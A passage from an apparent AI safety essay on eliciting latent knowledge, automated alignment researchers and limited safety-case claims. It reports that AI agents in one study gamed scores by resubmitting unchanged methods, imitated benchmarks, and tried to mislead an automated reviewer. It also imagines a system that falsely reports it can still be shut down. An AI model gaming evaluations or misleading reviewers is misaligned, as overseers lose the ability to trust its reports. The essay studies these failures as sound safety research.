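Each concept has a one-line definition in plain English, and the scores come from fixed rules or from language models that learned these concepts from people. Scoring deception, defined as "Stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured", even requires establishing what the model knows. That is feasible for ordinary facts, but it becomes the elicitation problem once the model knows things that its testers don't.

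Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed. They give eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a hard-to-supervise task, and cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgment lets their errors through. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. As one remedy, they suggest generating an evaluation automatically from a few examples of a new failure, but somebody has to recognise those examples first.

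Other agents have worked on problems closer to elicitation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one's supervision, and outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were scored on how much of the performance gap each idea recovered. Computing that score requires correct labels, so the agents may get very good at the substitute experiment without testing the assumption it depends on.

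Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and a few tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. The researchers could catch the cheating because they had written clear rules. Such rules would be difficult to write for research on concepts that nobody understands.

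At best, AI agents doing this research would find a solution that people can check, such as a proof that a training method produces the direct translator. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each human researcher. But if people can't check the work and have to trust an agent's claim that the elicitation assumption holds, they are already relying on that assumption to get a true answer.

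### Limiting the claim

A developer can also state exactly where an assumption has support in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a hypothetical case, a developer might claim that tests support the elicitation assumption under three conditions: the model learned mainly from human text, its outcome training used at most a tenth of the total computing power, and experts can answer the questions within a day. If the developer doubled the outcome training or let the model do much more of its reasoning without words, the claim would lapse until somebody repeated the tests.

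Chen and colleagues have already narrowed their claim in this way. They dropped the word "Reliably" from the title of the study's later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. In the first version, they wrote that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. In the later one, they write only that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance decide this, instead of open-ended human judgment. They also warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and note that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

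That last limit matters most for unfamiliar concepts. OpenAI's monitorability results for GPT-6 Astra could also support a limited claim, but they cover only that model. To use them in a safety case for its successor, OpenAI would have to say how much the training could change before the results stopped applying.

Limiting a claim takes little effort and helps other people see when they shouldn't rely on it. Its main weakness is that someone has to choose the limits without knowing what causes the failure. For instance, the kind of task may matter more than the share of outcome training, so a model could fail well inside the stated range. Developers also have a commercial reason to deploy systems outside the range, and a written limit doesn't stop them.

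### Whether anyone would notice

Suppose a future system reports whether people can still shut it down. Its concept of being able to shut it down matches ours in every situation anyone has tested, but differs in one nobody has thought of. When the system gets into that situation, it reports that people can still shut it down even though they can't.

Repeated testing might catch this beforehand if the difference shows up in the system's activations or if a tester happens to stage something similar. Of the four responses, it is the only one designed to detect such failures in real systems, but it could easily miss this one. The builder and breaker method can't detect a failure in a particular system, but it could have identified the danger on paper before the system existed. If it ever yields a method that works in the worst case, developers won't need to notice such failures because the system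 will give the true answer.

A limited claim wouldn't reveal the failure either, but it might include the fact that nobody had tested situations of this kind, which would give an overseer a reason to distrust the "yes".

Automated researchers would notice the failure only if somebody had written a benchmark that covered the situation. Without one, they could raise the system's scores on every existing benchmark and leave the failure in place. Developers would then trust the system more, so using automated researchers is the response that most needs a clearly limited claim alongside it.
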